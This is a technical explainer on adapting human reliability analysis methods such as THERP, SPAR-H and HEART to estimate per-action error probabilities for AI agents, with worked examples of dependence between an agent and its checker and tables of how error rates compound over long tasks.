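# Estimating per-action error probabilities for AI agents with human reliability methods

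## What a per-action error probability is

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people can make in a technical system and estimating their probabilities. Engineers developed it mostly for nuclear power plants, where an operator who misreads an alarm or opens the wrong valve can turn an equipment fault into an accident. Alan Swain, who built the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), defined HRA broadly as "any method by which human reliability is estimated". *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) still uses that definition. Most of the methods produce a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew gets a particular action wrong in particular circumstances.

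AI agents now also work through long sequences of actions, and anyone who deploys one has reason to want to know how often it gets a single action wrong and which conditions change that rate.

### Actions and opportunities for error

An agent is a language model and the software around it, which together pursue a task by choosing actions and reading their results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this software into a harness and a scaffold, which run the model in a loop. The loop distinguishes an agent from a model that is prompted only once.

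Take an online shop whose agent processes refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, retrieves the returns policy, decides whether the customer qualifies, works out the amount, calls the payment tool and sends a confirmation. That makes six actions, each of which a reviewer could mark right or wrong by itself. Every time the agent works out an amount, it has one opportunity for the error "wrong amount". The per-action error probability is then a simple ratio:

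p = errors of a given kind ÷ opportunities for that error, under stated conditions

If the agent calculates 2,000 amounts and gets 10 wrong, p is 0.005. Analysts use the same ratio for people. *Neural network based human reliability analysis method in production systems* (2022) gives the example of 10 errors in 20 opportunities, or 50%, and adds that gathering the counts is not simple.

An error probability can change greatly with the "stated conditions". *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some entries from IDHEAS-DATA, a collection of human error rates from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one pair of entries, the rate at which operators dismiss critical data while assessing an emergency is 0.0016 if they have no mistaken expectation and 0.25 if they do, a factor of more than 150 for the same task. Both values come from expert judgment. Conditions also affect agents.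 *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that usually gives accurate recommendations but falls back on generic advice when rate limits cut it off from the customer's order history. An error rate measured while every tool responds would be too low for that agent when rate limits apply.

An agent's average error rate also depends on its operational profile, the mix of task types and conditions it meets in use. Suppose the refund agent errs on 0.2% of lookups and 3% of eligibility decisions. If 90% of its actions are lookups and the rest are eligibility decisions, its average error rate is 0.48%. If the split is even, the same agent's average is 1.6%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* similarly shows that a single agent's scores vary substantially between benchmarks. A rate for each kind of action is therefore more useful than one overall figure, because the deployer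 can reweight the rates when the mix shifts.

### How finely to cut, and who judges

Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 refunds and finds 30 with one mistake each. The error rate is 3% per refund, or 0.5% per action, since each refund takes six actions. If the reviewer splits each action into five smaller ones, such as the separate fields of a tool call, the same 30 mistakes give a rate of 0.1% per action. A comparison between two agents therefore means little unless both error rates use the same unit.

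An agent's actions have no natural unit. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, had to choose one for an agent operating a nuclear simulator. They settled on actions larger than a mouse click but smaller than a whole procedure step, such as starting a component, adjusting a valve or choosing a branch of the procedure. An analyst can also divide actions too finely. In Hildebrandt and Arigi's *From Checklists to Chatbots* (2025), two HRA experts reviewed Claude Opus 4.1's analysis of a ruptured steam generator tube. The model had treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate events. The experts wanted them combined, because operators alternate between the two and each affects the other. Splitting such actions gives two error rates that look independent but are not. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge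 Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, therefore wants the analyst to fix the action's boundary, its success criterion and the definition of failure before rating any conditions.

An agent's errors can create extra actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one with eighty operations. If most of the added steps are harmless retries, they increase the denominator, so the agent's measured error rate falls even as its performance gets worse. Counting only the steps a task requires as opportunities for error avoids this problem, but leaves out errors made during the extra steps.

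Then someone has to decide which action was wrong. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest fault that led to the failure, and compared 88 of the results with human labels for the "decisive" mistake. The two matched exactly in 45% of runs and were within one step of each other in 59%. They differed partly because the human labelers looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run, and often an earlier plan already contained the wrong belief. Choosing the earlier step moves an error from "web search" to "planning", which changes both error rates even though the total number of errors stays the same.

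Some failures are not caused by any action of the model. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the same data, a content filter at the model provider crashed the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The original labels attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting such runs separately from agent errors. These failures still matter to a deployer because the customer receives a wrong answer, but a better model would not prevent them.

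Automated grading introduces its own mistakes, so some of an agent's apparent error rate comes from the grader. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to read each run, list the errors and score their severity from 0 to 10, which makes large counts practical. But Princeton found that agents' safety and predictability scores almost all improved on a set of tasks with the grading errors removed.

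### Why risk analysts want the number

Human reliability analysis (HRA) was developed to provide inputs to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which computes the chance of an accident from the chances of the component and human failures that lead to it. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) lists the three questions behind PRA: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of PRA. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes PRA's two main tools. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backward through AND and OR gates to the equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts from an initial disturbance and branches forward, with a probability at each point where a safety system or an operator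 succeeds or fails. HRA provides the human error probabilities used in both.

A deployer with measured error rates could use a fault tree to compare designs, place checks and bound harm, as this small example with invented figures shows. For the refund agent, the unwanted event is a payment the customer was not owed. It happens if the agent wrongly approves the claim (0.01) or gets the amount wrong (0.005), and an automatic check then misses the mistake (0.2). If the errors are independent, the result is about 3 bad payments per 1,000 refunds. Halving the rate of wrong approvals would reduce that to 2, while halving the check's miss rate would reduce it to 1.5, so improving the check is better if the two improvements cost about the same. At 10,000 refunds a month, each capped at $200, the expected monthly loss without either improvement is at most about $6,000.

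Bounding harm requires a separate rate for each kind of error. Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security* notes that agent failures range from misformatted results to deleted production databases and unauthorized purchases, and that standard accuracy metrics give them all equal weight.

How low the error rate has to be depends on the use. Bye contrasts AI engineers' talk of 94% correct answers with nuclear process control, where the relevant failure rates are around one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure has no stated unit (per demand, per hour or per year), so the comparison is rough, but no choice of unit is likely to account for such a large difference.

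Whether PRA suits AI in general is a separate dispute. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical PRA fits AI poorly because it assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system can fail, while language models in open-ended settings can fail in ways that mask the error. Their objection applies most strongly to general-purpose systems and societal risks, which they write about. A refund agent with six tools and a written policy is much closer to the kind of system PRA was made for.

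### The simplest model

Suppose a task needs N actions, all of them correct, and each goes wrong with the same probability p. The chance of getting through without an error is

success over N steps = (1 − p)^N

If errors are independent and p = 0.01, the chance of completing a task without an error falls below one half at 69 steps. For small p, this happens at about 0.69/p steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets an agent take on a task about ten times as long with the same chance of making no errors.

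| Error probability per action | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Below one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

The formula can also convert a target success rate for the whole task into a maximum error probability for each action. *New Paper*, a post introducing the Princeton group's reliability study, puts the accuracy needed for autonomous work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999%. If that means success per task, the error probability per action in a 100-step task can be at most one in 100,000 for the lower target and one in ten million for the higher.

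The model assumes equal error rates, independent errors and no recovery. The refund agent's error rates differ between steps, since deciding on eligibility is harder than looking up an order. Multiplying a separate (1 − p) for each step accounts for this, and step-by-step methods such as THERP start from that calculation. The error rate may also drift as a run gets longer.

The assumption that errors are independent is more troublesome. An agent that opens the wrong customer's order will probably get the amount wrong too. Wang and colleagues, who call the formula "only a baseline", note that dependence can make the true figure much higher or lower. For example, 100 runs of 69 steps with 69 errors in total have an error rate of 1% per action. About half the runs will be error-free if the errors are scattered at random, but 90 will be if the errors all fall in the same ten runs.

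Agents often notice and repair their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, were followed by self-recovery within the same run. If every error had the same 54.8% chance of recovery, a raw error rate of 0.01 would give an unrecovered error rate of about 0.0045, and the halfway point would move from 69 steps to about 153.

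### Language models in human reliability analysis so far

Most work that combines language models with HRA still studies human error. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers the use of AI to process data, detect human errors and update human error probabilities as workload changes. Xiao and colleagues built KRAIL to save analysts the slow search through IDHEAS-DATA. Four model-driven agents break a case down into its tasks, context, mental activities and time limits. The system then matches the result to entries in the tables, and an expert accepts or corrects the match before the system returns a base error probability. Public case data were scarce, so the team generated its test cases with language models and expert help. The reported accuracy may therefore not hold in real plants.

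Full analyses are harder to automate. The experts in Hildebrandt and Arigi's test found that the model's analysis showed sound knowledge of the plant but skipped required steps and mixed up terms from different methods. Hildebrandt's later remedy is to give the model a written contract for every step that specifies the required inputs, the permitted sources and when the model must stop and report a gap.

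Other researchers use language models to simulate the operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the control-room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew kept its wrong diagnosis for 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 for the real crew. This match is limited evidence that the models behave like real operators, because a moderator program sends them hidden corrections whenever they drift from the historical pattern, for instance by recovering too early. The framework's overall pass rates for face validity were 43.5% and 52.6%.

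There is much less work on agents' own errors. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) match twelve standard causes of human error to counterparts in agents, but they don't assign probabilities to them. For example, the counterpart of fatigue is a task that needs more context than the agent can process, and the counterpart of pressure is putting speed ahead of accuracy.

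Park and colleagues come closest to a direct application. Their software logs each action that a language model proposes in the nuclear simulator, along with the procedure step, the plant state before the action, and whether a validation layer accepted it. The log records the opportunities for error, which are often the hardest part to reconstruct afterward. It identifies only some of the errors, because the validation layer catches forbidden values and unavailable moves but does not yet fully check whether a permitted action was the right one. The published test run contains two accepted actions and four deliberately bad ones, which is enough to show that the logging works, but the team reports no error rate.

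Skogstad and colleagues considered fitting AI into the existing categories of HRA methods, for example as part of the operator's software or, more speculatively, as a teammate. They judged that the values in those methods would still be unsuitable, because nobody set them with AI in mind, and that new task types and context factors made for AI systems would be ideal. They were considering AI that assists a human operator. For an agent working alone, the base rates themselves would have to come from new measurements.

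## THERP: splitting a job into steps and adjusting for linked errors

Swain's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how often a job will go wrong by splitting it into small steps, giving each step an error probability and combining the results. Swain presented an early version in 1962 while working at Sandia Laboratories, which wanted to know how reliably people assembled nuclear weapons. In *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, Boring (2012) says that Swain's group spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mostly for weapons work, before he adapted the method to reactors. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used it on nuclear plants. A THERP handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission came out as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. A 2009 review counted 39 human reliability analysis methods, and Boring traces much of what the newer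 ones do back to THERP.

### From a list of steps to a probability

In Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), the analyst first visits the plant, reads the procedures and talks or walks through the job. A task analysis then breaks the job into separate actions and identifies the errors possible at each. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) sorts errors into five kinds: omitting a step, doing it wrongly, doing steps out of order, adding an act that doesn't belong, and acting at the wrong time. According to Bell and Swain, in most analyses the analyst assesses whether someone follows each instruction correctly and only occasionally considers acts outside the procedure. An AI agent with broad permissions needs a wider search for possible errors,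 since its worst ones may be actions nobody requested.

The analyst next draws an event tree that forks at each step. Every branch after the first fork has a conditional probability, the chance of that outcome given what happened earlier. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all paths that end in failure gives the probability that the job fails.

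In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician uses the same test equipment to calibrate three instruments. The technician has a 0.01 probability of setting up the equipment wrongly, which always leads to miscalibrating the first instrument. When the second instrument also seems to need adjusting, the technician becomes suspicious 90% of the time and finds the mistake. A technician who isn't suspicious by then won't question the third adjustment. The probability of miscalibrating all three is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001. Ignoring the shared equipment and treating the miscalibrations as independent errors, each with probability 0.01, would give 0.000001, which is a thousand times too low.

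Once the tree's shape is settled, the analyst gives each error branch a nominal probability from the handbook's tables, which cover actions such as reading a meter, restoring a valve and checking someone else's work. The handbook's general value for omitting a step or doing it wrongly is 0.003. Each value has uncertainty bounds, generally a factor of 3 or 10 on either side, which Bell and Swain describe as subjective judgment. The analyst then adjusts the values for performance shaping factors such as stress and inexperience. Unless otherwise noted, the tables' values are for normal plant operation, qualified staff with at least six months in the job, a tolerable control room and no protective clothing.

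Two adjustments remain. Dependence allows for one error changing the probability of another. Recovery allows for someone detecting and correcting an error before it does damage, and THERP handles it by multiplication:

unrecovered error = chance of the error × chance of failing to recover from it

Suppose a technician takes a backup generator offline for a weekly test and forgets to reconnect it with probability 0.01. An inspector who looks right afterward misses the mistake with probability 0.1, so the chance of an unrecovered error is 0.001. An unrecovered error leaves the generator offline for 168 hours, until the next test, so the generator is unavailable 0.1% of the time on average. Swain and Guttmann show that a second check after 96 hours, with a 5% chance of missing the mistake, shortens the expected outage after an unrecovered error to 104.4 hours. Unavailability falls to about 0.06%.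 The same calculation would suit an agent that maintains a database, where the harm from a wrong entry often depends on how long it stays there.

After accounting for recovery from errors, the analyst varies the uncertain inputs to see which ones change the result, then passes the final probabilities to the probabilistic risk assessment team.

### The five dependence equations

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.1 is correct only if 0.1 is the inspector's chance of missing this technician's mistakes. Analysts often know only how accurate an inspector is in general. Swain and Guttmann's dependence model converts that general figure into a conditional one by assigning each pair of actions one of five levels of dependence.

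Suppose an agent edits a customer record and gets it wrong with probability 0.01. A second model call then checks the edit. If the second call's errors were independent of the agent's, it would miss a wrong edit with probability p = 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | At p = 0.01 | Wrong edit that the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
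| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At 100,000 edits a month, between 10 and 1,000 wrong records get past the check, depending only on the level of dependence. The figure is 1,000 at complete dependence, because the check then catches no errors.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite the five equations as one:

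chance of a second error after a first = p + a(1 − p)

Here a is the degree of dependence, the fraction of the way the probability moves from its independent value, p, to 1. The five levels set a to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1.

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on a. At high dependence, using a checker that is ten times as accurate (p = 0.001) lowers the rate of missed wrong edits by only about 1%. Keeping the original checker and reducing dependence from high to low lowers the rate by 88%. If the equations hold for agents, a deployer should give the checker different information or a different method before paying for a stronger model.

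The weak effect of p was deliberate. Hamza explains in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that THERP's developers considered dependent errors a separate class of behavior, substantially different from independent ones. That judgment was about people, and it is an open question whether a stronger checker would catch more of the editor's mistakes when both are agents.

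For longer jobs, THERP adjusts each step's error probability only for the outcome of the step immediately before it. If step one fails and step two succeeds, the failure at step one doesn't affect the probability for step three. Swain and Guttmann admitted that this isn't entirely valid, but thought a finer model was pointless while the basic error rates were so uncertain. The simplification is serious for an agent, because a wrong customer number from step one can stay in its context and cause an error at step ten.

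### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann give guidelines rather than fixed rules for judging dependence. Dependence rises when two actions are close together in space or time, when they serve the same function, and when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who is unsure between two levels of dependence should choose the higher one. If the joint probability is very low, the analyst should check for a missed link between the actions.

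Preparing a tax return illustrates most of the range. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way has high dependence between the two attempts. Adding from the bottom up the second time reduces dependence to low but not zero, because the person can still misread a handwritten 3 as an 8 both times. If the person waits a day and starts again without the earlier work, the arithmetic becomes essentially independent. But they are likely to misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again, so dependence for that error is high or complete.

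The level of dependence therefore varies with the kind of error as well as the pair of actions. Two switches that an operator normally turns together have complete dependence for omission, since an operator who forgets one will forget the other. But if the switches turn in opposite directions, the operator can still turn one the wrong way and the other correctly, so dependence for that error is not complete. Similarly, a model call that checks a record edit might have low dependence for typing errors and high dependence for misunderstanding the customer's request, a difference that a single level for the checker would hide.

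### Where the constants came from

The values of 5%, about 15% and 50% came from judgment about which results looked believable. The Reactor Safety Study had used geometric means. For moderate dependence, it took the geometric mean of the joint probabilities at zero and complete dependence. In the record example, this gives 0.001, while the later equation gives 0.0015.

Swain and Guttmann considered two other scales for dependence. On a logarithmic scale, two actions with low dependence and an error probability of 0.003 each would both fail with a probability of about 0.00004. They thought this would often understate the influence of human error. They also tried spacing the levels evenly, at about 25%, 50% and 75%, but the step from zero to low dependence was too large. In the record example, the joint probability would jump from 0.0001 to about 0.0026. They called the values they chose "interim"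 and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

Yang and Park note that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the constants have no documented technical basis. They estimated the constant *a* for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a simplified reactor simulator, and got about 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from only one or two runs in which both actions failed, so the spread could be mostly noise. The results give no support to the values 5%, 15% and 50%.

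### Linked errors can help or hurt

Positive dependence between errors makes a job with a check or a backup more likely to fail, because the job fails only when both actions fail. When every step has to succeed, positive dependence makes the job more likely to succeed, provided that each step's own error rate stays the same.

Suppose an agent runs a two-step task 100 times and gets each step wrong in 10 runs. On average, 81 runs have no errors if the errors are independent, and 90 if they are fully linked, because both steps then fail in the same 10 runs. But if the second step is a check on the first, fully linked errors mean the check misses all 10 of the first step's errors, instead of 1 on average.

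THERP uses equations of the same form for success after success, with the probability of success in place of p. The table below applies them to the two-step task and to a run of 100 necessary steps, each with an error probability of 0.01.

| Dependence | Two steps, error 0.1 each: no errors | Same steps: both wrong | 100 steps, error 0.01 each: no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.81 | 0.01 | 37% |
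| Low | 0.81 | 0.015 | 38% |
| Moderate | 0.82 | 0.023 | 42% |
| High | 0.86 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.10 | 99% |

Low dependence barely changes the estimate for the long run of steps, but it makes the check about 1.5 times as likely to fail. This difference grows as errors become rarer. In the record example, where both error probabilities are 0.01, low dependence makes an undetected error six times as likely. Wrongly assuming independence usually distorts the estimate for a checker more than the estimate for a chain of steps.

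Many systems contain both arrangements. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, water flows if a third valve and at least one of the first two work. Each valve has an equipment failure probability of 0.001, and someone must reset it after maintenance. If every reset has an error probability of 0.01, high dependence raises the chance of system failure from 0.011 to 0.014. If the third reset has an error probability of 0.05, high dependence lowers the chance from 0.051 to 0.038. Swain and Guttmann found no convenient way to predict the effect without doing the calculation.

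The equations leave the second action's overall error rate unchanged only when both actions have the same rate. Otherwise they pull the second rate toward the first. If the first action has an error probability of 0.01 and the second 0.001, high dependence raises the second action's overall rate to 0.0055. A rate measured during a real job already reflects the influence of earlier steps, so using it as p counts the dependence twice. Yang and Park avoided this by taking p from another HRA method instead of their own runs, but this made their estimates of a depend on that method's value.

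Dependence can also be negative, when an error makes the next one less likely. Swain and Guttmann mention an alarm that prompts more careful work, and an error message from a tool might also make an agent more careful. They left negative dependence out of their model because they considered it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant. Herberger and Boring later compared THERP's dependence levels with the full range of probabilistic dependence and found that the levels do not cover all of it.

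### IDHEAS-DEP and the context of the next action

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer model starts with why two errors are linked, which a THERP dependence level does not record. Under *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), the analyst assesses how a first failure changes the context in which people attempt the next action.

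The analyst first looks for five relationships between the actions: shared functions or systems, the same location, the same people, closeness in time, and shared procedures. If there are none, the error probability for the second action stays the same. If the first failure always leads to the second, that probability becomes 1. For cases in between, the analyst examines what has changed more closely. The guidance describes three types of dependence. Consequential dependence occurs when the first failure alters the situation, for example by using up time or creating extra work. Cognitive dependence comes from shared information or a shared understanding of events. Resource-sharing dependence occurs when both actions draw on the same limited staff, tools or supplies.

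A quick screening gives each applicable factor a probability of its own and combines these with the second action's individual error probability, as if each were a separate chance to fail. Take the record checker again, with invented values. Its individual miss rate is 0.01. It reads the editor's summary instead of the customer's message, which adds a factor of 0.1, and the editor has used up most of the time allowed, which adds 0.05. The chance of missing a wrong edit becomes

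1 − (0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

This is about the same as THERP's moderate level, but it also shows a way to lower the miss rate. If the checker reads the customer's message itself, the factor of 0.1 disappears and the miss rate falls to about 0.06, THERP's low level. The two methods agree because p + a(1 − p) is the same calculation with a single factor. So, at least in screening, the newer model changes how analysts justify the number more than how they compute it. For a more precise answer, the analyst recalculates the second action's error probability from its changed tasks, conditions and available time.

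The guidance deals with failures in pairs, and Kichline and colleagues do not let an earlier success lower the probability of a later error. This is cautious for a checker. But in a chain where every step is necessary, linked errors make it more likely that all the steps succeed, and the model cannot represent this benefit as THERP's success equations do.

### Which parts apply to agents

THERP's arithmetic applies to software as well as people, so an analyst can list an agent's actions, draw the tree, multiply conditional probabilities and include recovery in the same way. The calibration example also carries over with little change. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account and then updates three fields has made one error with three consequences.

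Swain and Guttmann also tell analysts to use measured conditional probabilities wherever they exist and to fall back on the five levels only when they don't. Plants seldom have such data, but a deployer can often produce them by collecting an agent's wrong edits and running the checker on each one. Say the checker misses 60 of 200. Its conditional miss rate is 0.3, and with an editing error rate of 0.01 the chance of an undetected wrong edit is 0.003. Nobody has to choose a level. To compare the result with THERP's scale, Yang and Park's formula recovers the degree of dependence:

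a = (m − wp) / (w(1 − p))

Here w is the number of first errors and m is the number of those followed by a second error. With p = 0.01, a is 0.29, between moderate and high dependence. Researchers have also begun to measure how often different language models make the same mistakes, which helps in choosing a checker.

The tables of nominal probabilities do not transfer to agents, and they were uncertain even for people. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the estimates are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants. Most also concern following rules, and relatively few cover the interpretation and decisions that make up much of an agent's work. Swain and Guttmann wrote that they "make no apology" for relying heavily on their own judgment, and hoped that others would check their figures. The uncertainty bounds and the adjustments for conditions also need new measurements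 for agents. Hamza points out that THERP assumes elementary errors, such as skipping a step, occur at a constant rate, and this assumption needs to be checked against new measurements too.

The guidelines for choosing a level are also partly about people. THERP usually assumes zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure once an operator has started to follow it. An agent feeds the output of each step into the next, so a deployer would have to test that assumption. Physical distance between controls and differences in rank have no obvious counterpart when one model does both jobs. Elapsed time has a partial counterpart, because a new model call without the earlier conversation has no record of the first attempt, much like the taxpayer who starts again the next day. But if the same model reads the same ambiguous instruction, it may still misread it in the same way.

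## SPAR-H and HEART: multiplying a base rate by working conditions

A THERP analysis, with its step-by-step table lookups, takes considerable training and time. Two simpler methods, SPAR-H and HEART, avoid most of that work by taking a base error rate for a broad type of task and multiplying it by numbers that represent working conditions. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and first released it in 1995. J. C. Williams developed HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) in the mid-1980s, and analysts in the UK still use it widely.

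### Two base rates and eight factors

SPAR-H has two types of task. Diagnosis covers all mental work, from interpreting instruments to deciding to act, and has a base error rate of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision, such as pressing a button or turning a dial, and has a base error rate of 0.001. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both in almost every case, because people rarely act without deciding something first. For the refund agent, judging whether a customer qualifies would be diagnosis, and calling the payment tool would be action.

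The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors (PSFs), the conditions that raise or lower an error probability. Every factor has a nominal level with a multiplier of 1. The table shows the other levels in the 2005 version.

| Factor | Adverse levels | Favorable levels |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | barely adequate 10; inadequate: certain failure | extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | high 2; extreme 5 | none |
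| Complexity | moderate 2; high 5 | obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | low: 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | high 0.5 |
| Procedures | poor 5; incomplete 20; missing 50 | diagnostic procedures 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
| Ergonomics | poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | degraded 5; unfit: certain failure | none |
| Work processes | poor: 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | good: 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

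Suppose an operator has to recognize a leak and close a valve under high stress, and the procedure for identifying the leak is poor. The diagnosis has an error probability of 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1, and the action has an error probability of 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 0.1 + 0.002 − (0.1 × 0.002), or about 0.102.

Whaley and colleagues advise using a multiplier other than 1 only when the analyst has enough information about a factor and judges that it drives performance. An analyst who knows nothing about the procedures therefore assigns them a 1 and gets the same estimate as one who has read them and found them adequate. A deployer can log an agent's conditions on every run, so it seldom needs to default to 1 for lack of information.

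The guidance also suggests a minimum of 0.00001 for any single error probability. A man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance per hour of dying from a heart attack, so an operator's error probability can't sensibly be much lower than that. Agents can also fail for outside reasons, such as an outage at the model provider. If outages stop one job in 10,000, reducing the calculated error rate to one in a million hardly changes how often jobs fail.

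### Correcting for several adverse factors

Extreme stress (5), high complexity (5) and incomplete procedures (20) together multiply the base rate by 500. For an action, that gives 0.5. For a diagnosis, it gives 5, which is not a probability. The 2005 manual therefore has a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

HEP = N·M / (N·(M − 1) + 1)

Here N is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers. The action's error probability falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.499, or about 0.33, and the diagnosis's error probability becomes 0.83.

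The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base rate of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 999, which is a probability of 500/1,499, again 0.33. However large the odds become, the probability stays below 1. When errors are rare, the two calculations nearly agree. For example, a multiplier of 10 on a base rate of 0.001 gives 0.0100 without the correction and 0.0099 with it.

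Because the correction applies only in some cases, adding an adverse factor can lower the calculated error probability. Incomplete procedures and high complexity give a diagnosis an error probability of 0.01 × 20 × 5 = 1, or certain failure. If stress is also high, there are three adverse factors, so the correction applies and the probability falls to 0.67. Whaley and colleagues apply the correction when the uncorrected probability would exceed 1, which gives the same two values here. Multiplying the odds in every case would give 0.50 without the added stress and 0.67 with it.

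### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman trace most of the multipliers to THERP in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007). The complexity multipliers, for example, come from THERP's error probabilities for responding to several alarms at once: 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six. The developers treated three alarms as nominal, which gave multipliers of 2 and 5. The multipliers below 1 have no direct link to THERP or any data. Experts inferred them and chose cautious values.

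The multiplier can depend heavily on which THERP table the developers chose. For missing procedures, a THERP table on checking tasks suggests a multiplier of 2. The 1995 version of SPAR-H used 10, and the 2005 version used 50, taken from another THERP table.

The 1995 version also had a single factor for complexity, stress and workload, which multiplied the base rate by at most 5 if time was adequate. In 1999 the developers split it into available time, stress and complexity. Extreme stress and high complexity each kept a multiplier of 5, so together they now multiply the base rate by 25. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply in practice and may not be independent.

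### HEART's judged proportions

HEART starts from a list of generic task types, each with its own nominal error rate. Restoring a system to its original state by following procedures, with some checking, has a rate of 0.003. The analyst then picks the error-producing conditions that apply. Each has a maximum effect, the factor by which it raises the error rate at its worst, and the analyst judges what proportion of that effect is present:

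effect = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

Take an operator who has to isolate a bypass line. The operator is fairly inexperienced (maximum effect 3, proportion 0.4), has to use a technique opposite to the usual one (6, proportion 1) and underestimates the risk (4, proportion 0.8). The three effects are 1.8, 6 and 3.4, so the error probability is

0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4 ≈ 0.11

A second analyst who halves every proportion gets effects of 1.4, 3.5 and 2.2 and an error probability of 0.03. Both analysts chose the same task type and conditions, and no measurement would settle which proportions are right. Williams also never fully released the data behind the maximum effects, so others cannot review them.

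The proportion in HEART's formula would be easier to justify for agents, because many of their working conditions can be measured. For example, a deployer can fill an agent's context to 20%, 50% and 80% of its limit and record the error rate at each level. Three or four such measurements would test the formula's assumption that the effect increases linearly from none to the maximum.

### The eight factors for an agent

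**Available time**, which Whaley and colleagues compare with the time the task needs, has a close counterpart for agents. It is a limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), tool calls or seconds, compared with what successful runs use without a limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that token and compute use varies widely between runs of the same task, especially for open-ended tasks, so a budget that is ample on average will be too small for some runs. The share of successful unlimited runs that would have fit within the budget is a better measure than the average.

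**Stress** has no good counterpart in AI agents. In SPAR-H it includes fear, heat, noise, radiation and the feeling of being short of time, which Whaley and colleagues keep separate from the time actually available. A deployer can test whether a prompt that demands an immediate answer changes an agent's error rate, but it is better to record the demand as a difference in wording than to assume the agent is under stress.

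**Complexity** transfers well to agents. SPAR-H analysts look for ambiguity, many variables, simultaneous tasks and demands on memory. For an agent, these become how ambiguous the instructions are, how many rules it has to reconcile, and how much context it has to search for the relevant fact. SPAR-H's "obvious diagnosis" also has an equivalent, such as an error message that names the missing field.

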